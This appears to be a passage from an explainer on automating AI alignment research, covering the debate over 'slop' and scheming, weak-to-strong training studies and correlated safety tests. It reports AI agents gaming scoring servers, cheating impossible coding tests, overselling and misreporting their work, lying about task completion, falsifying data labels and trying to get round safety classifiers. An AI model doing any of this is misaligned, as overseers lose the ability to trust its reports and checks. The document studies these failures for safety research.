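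The same commenter doubted that slop makes much difference, because companies would build superintelligence even if the AI honestly answered "I don't know". Demski accepted that his position depends partly on an honest "I don't know" being much better than convincing slop. Wentworth's story has the same limit, because false confidence causes the disaster only if the company would have stopped without it.

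Buck Shlegeris, who works on preventing harm from scheming AI at the nonprofit Redwood Research, called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of his own field's main limitations. He was unconvinced that the field should get less than about 20% of the effort spent on safety research. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to stop scheming AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research, and that slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AI was also scheming. Wentworth agreed this might be true, but thought scheming was unlikely to be the main obstacle at that stage.

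About eight months later, Wentworth explained in the thread why he had not answered Shlegeris's first comment. He said they had identified their central disagreement, over whether early AI systems are likely to scheme and how hard that would be to fix, but added that "we haven't had that debate". Neither had argued his side in detail, so although the post shows how slop could lead to disaster, it doesn't establish that slop is more likely to do so than scheming.

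A commenter who develops safety tests argued that early AI systems may not have to solve the alignment of superintelligence, but only the easier problem of building successors at least as trustworthy as humans. Wentworth's post already considers a longer chain of gradually more powerful systems. He argues that each generation would have to ensure that the next was safe and also that it did good alignment research. Smaller steps make each problem easier, but they also mean that someone has to recognise good research more often.

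### Would success on checkable problems earn trust?

One commenter replied to Wentworth that people will not have to judge an AI by its alignment research alone. If AI systems solved old puzzles in physics and biology, and made surprising predictions that turned out to be correct, the commenter argued, people would surely know that the systems could produce more than slop.

Wentworth expects the same AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop about alignment. Problems with easily checked answers differ systematically from problems without them, so he wouldn't be surprised if ability at the first kind didn't carry over to the second. Like Yudkowsky, he expects training to reward work that appeals to the raters' biases, which would widen the gap. He thought the gap was already visible in early 2025, when AI did best in mathematics and programming contests and produced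 more slop on problems whose answers were harder to check.

Wentworth is right that success in physics would not prove an AI's alignment research sound. It would still be evidence of general research ability, and should raise people's estimate of how many of the AI's alignment proposals are good. Whether that would be enough depends on how easily judges mistake bad proposals for good ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these two things matter. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 proposals, of which 10 (1%) are sound. A judge accepts 95% of the sound proposals and 5% of the flawed ones. On average, the judge accepts 9.5 sound proposals and 49.5 flawed ones, so only about 16% of the accepted proposals are sound. Now suppose that training has optimised the proposals to please this judge, until half of the flawed ones pass. The judge then accepts 495 flawed proposals, and only about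 2% of the accepted proposals are sound. The table also includes a better AI, half of whose proposals are sound.

| Proposals that are sound | Flawed proposals the judge accepts | Accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% |

The commenter hopes success in other fields will show that AI belongs in the lower half of the table. Wentworth fears that training on human approval will raise the rate from 5% to 50%. Even with the better AI, the company would then face a one-in-three chance that an accepted proposal was flawed.

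A second judge could help a great deal. If both judges have the original error rates and make their mistakes independently, about 78% of the proposals they both accept are sound, even when only 1% of the submissions are. But if both judges wrongly accept the same flawed proposals, the second adds nothing. Wentworth made a similar point to Shlegeris about asking an AI the same question twice in different words. If there is one natural mistake, the AI may make it both times and give the same wrong answer.

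## What AI systems doing research have shown so far

In 2025, two defenders of automated alignment research answered Yudkowsky and Wentworth by asking which parts of the research people can already check, and whether those parts could help with the rest.

### Starting with the checkable part

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts alignment research by how people evaluate it. They can check empirical work by running experiments, and some mathematical work by formal proof. They can check conceptual work, such as arguing about whether a test on today's models is evidence about superintelligence, mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith would first automate the work that experiments and proofs can check, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to help automate the conceptual work. For example, automated experiments might turn up a better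 way to train models to judge arguments. Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot" at this, though it could fail in many ways.

Some readers doubted that the two kinds of work can be separated so neatly, since somebody has to decide what an experiment's result means. A commenter on the essay added that research on making AI more capable can always fall back on crude measures such as revenue, and can recover from its failures, while alignment research can rely only on fallible human judgement. If so, alignment research may be harder to automate, however much effort goes into it.

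The safety researcher Josh Clymer addresses Wentworth's worry more directly in *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025). He summarises the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out": people want an AI's help because they don't know how to make powerful AI safe, so an AI that learns from them will repeat their bad ideas. Clymer proposes making human opinion a small part of the training. Developers would use internet data to generate tasks with known answers, such as predicting the result of an experiment that the AI hasn't read about. The AI would earn its reward by being right, so persuasive writing wouldn't help it, and it could become a somewhat better researcher than its trainers. Developers would finish with some fine-tuning using scalable oversight.

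Clymer accepts that the AI must be roughly aligned to begin with. His argument also depends on the AI carrying over good habits from questions with known answers to questions without known answers. One critic replied that an AI could tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, and might behave differently on each. Developers could prevent this only by keeping a lot of knowledge from the AI, which might make it useless as a research assistant.

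Leike uses the words "crisp" and "fuzzy" for a similar distinction. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and competent judges may disagree. In *Alignment is not solved* he reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress, and that he doesn't really know why. He considers automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task too, but doesn't think this has to delay it. He says researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and where an AI lacks judgement it could try lots of ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

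Repeating an experiment exposes a lucky result, but it doesn't help if the experiment measures the wrong thing. Leike himself wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes "research taste" to evaluate.

### Nine agents and a measurable problem

That remark accompanied the best-known trial of the plan so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for an AI more capable than they are.

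The score, called "performance gap recovered", has a simple definition:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A student that gets 70% of questions right, when its teacher gets 60% and the best possible score is 80%, has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results on a forum, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

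Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' methods carried over unevenly to other problems. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding model worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the score improved by half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only one method this way and suspect they adapted it badly.

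The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Some trained the same method with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Another agent changed its answer to a single question, resubmitted everything to the scoring server, and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and after they patched the system, the agents found new ones.

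Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even the legitimate score of 0.97 was measured on test data they had effectively tuned against. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence and still impressive.

Wen and colleagues also report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This is evidence from real alignment research for Leike's 2022 premise that evaluating research is easier than producing it. But Anthropic had chosen the problem because it was unusually easy to score, and Wen and colleagues expect that agents will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify if they learn only from results.

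A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid a separate benchmark from them until the end. Models trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

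Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and none of these was among the methods the study reported.

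Chen and colleagues then came closer to Leike's goal of having one model align a more capable one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures. The main study had used that audit only as a final test of its small models.

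Both studies fit Carlsmith's plan. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong training will eventually let people train AI systems that do research on fuzzy tasks, where human judges can offer only weak supervision, but nobody has yet shown that this works. The other check in Carlsmith's plan is formal proof, but nobody knows how to state "this AI will remain safe when it is much more powerful" in a form that a program could check.

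### Overselling, cheating and false claims of success

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has used AI agents heavily on work that is harder to score. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that they often oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. For example, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. When he asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

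AI reviewers were of limited help to him. Some accepted misleading reports even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. This is a problem for plans in which AI assistants find the flaws and people only confirm them.

Greenblatt is describing his own experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he says he pushes models harder than most users do. He doesn't think the models are sabotaging his work. He suspects that training has rewarded them for looking successful on tasks that are hard to grade. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on work like his, but he thought a similar problem was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing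 it.

The companies' own tests give firmer numbers on the narrower question of what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, and it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces the results for four other Claude models, which range from 37.5% to 45%. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests Anthropic may have run as few as 40 attempts for each, so small differences mean little.

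Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, set GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the model lied about completing it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. On Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive.

The published figures for later models measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Forkast reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but the staff were using it for everyday work, not a set of impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of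 observed failures does not show that a model is reliable. According to a critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels 0.17% of the time in a simulated research task.

Researchers seldom know in advance which problems they can solve, so impossible tasks are less artificial than they may seem. If an AI can't find a way to align its successor, its developers need it to tell them so.

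### Has Wentworth's prediction come true?

Wentworth predicted that AI would make real breakthroughs where answers are easy to check but produce slop about alignment. The evidence partly fits. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 far outdid two researchers on a problem with an automatic score, and the same model oversold its work to Greenblatt on tasks that had no such score. But a strong result on one convenient problem is not yet a breakthrough, and Chen and colleagues' agents did useful alignment research once someone supplied a score. The tasks also differed in ways other than how easy they were to check. Greenblatt's, for example, were often very large and unlike the work most users give these models. A fair test would compare equally difficult tasks.

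A bigger obstacle to settling the matter is that the studies above describe only failures that somebody noticed. Wentworth's story depends on mistakes that competent people look at and approve, and none of these studies can show how many of those there were.

### Honest research, wrong verdict

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how such mistakes could lead to disaster even if no AI is scheming. In its scenario, an AI system helps with research on whether its successor is safe. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next system.

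The estimate could be wrong because some of the research is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than a human researcher's, partly because, as Yudkowsky argues, training on approval favours the errors people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later research may rely on arguments that people can't follow at all.

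In other sciences, researchers can recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, after experiments and a better theory gave them reason to reject it. Psychologists correct their mistakes less well because their hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, because they could discover it only through the disaster it causes.

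The estimate could also be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers are misleading.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten tests each come out favourable with probability 0.9 if a model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. Each favourable result is then three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the tests are independent, ten favourable results are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely from a safe model.

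Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes any model pass all ten, whether or not it is safe. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 41%. An unsafe model passes them all with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 10%. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 59,000 to about 4. The table shows how this affects the estimate of a company that began by thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

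| Chance of a shared flaw | Safe model passes all ten | Unsafe model passes all ten | Ratio | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.0006% | 59,000 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 36% | 1% | 35 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 19% |

More tests with the same flaw would not help. If there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw, passing all twenty of twenty tests favours "safe" by only about 2 to 1, which is weaker evidence than passing ten out of ten. Even a safe model would usually fail one or two of twenty working tests, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are broken. A different kind of test, which could go wrong for different reasons, would help.

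The size of the flaw is known in this example, but a real company would have to guess it, and the guess would matter more than nearly anything in the ten papers. AI could make guessing harder, because many copies of one model share the same training and may share blind spots, and because they can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. A company could ask an AI to pick the few papers that matter, but then it would have to trust the AI's choice.

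Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing remedies are ready. In debate, a form of scalable oversight, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, who may have to settle only one decisive step. This suits a chain of deductions better than an argument that combines many correlated probabilities. Their objection to training on easier tasks also applies to Clymer's proposal to train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design a better one. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI learns to predict a bad measure. Nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over to designing tests without being able to judge the new test.

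The paper shows how a false verdict could arise but doesn't estimate how often one would. It acknowledges that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### Tests with a known answer

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need tasks that are hard for the reviewers but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is work that only experts can judge. Non-experts would review it with AI help, and researchers would see how often they reached the expert's verdict. The other is research that people finished after a model's training data ends. The model would receive the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and continue it, and researchers would compare its conclusions with those the people reached.

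Other proposals address the problem of combining results. Researchers could ask AI systems to forecast sets of events that tend to happen together, to test whether the systems account for the connection or count the same evidence twice. They could also train an AI to replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies, and score it on how well another AI can work out the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would then have less research to check, with fewer hidden connections.

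The most direct proposal is a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count the ones the second team misses, which no study of ordinary AI research can do. The count would be only a rough guide to honest mistakes, since an error that an AI hides on instruction may be easier or harder to find than one that survived training because reviewers kept approving it.
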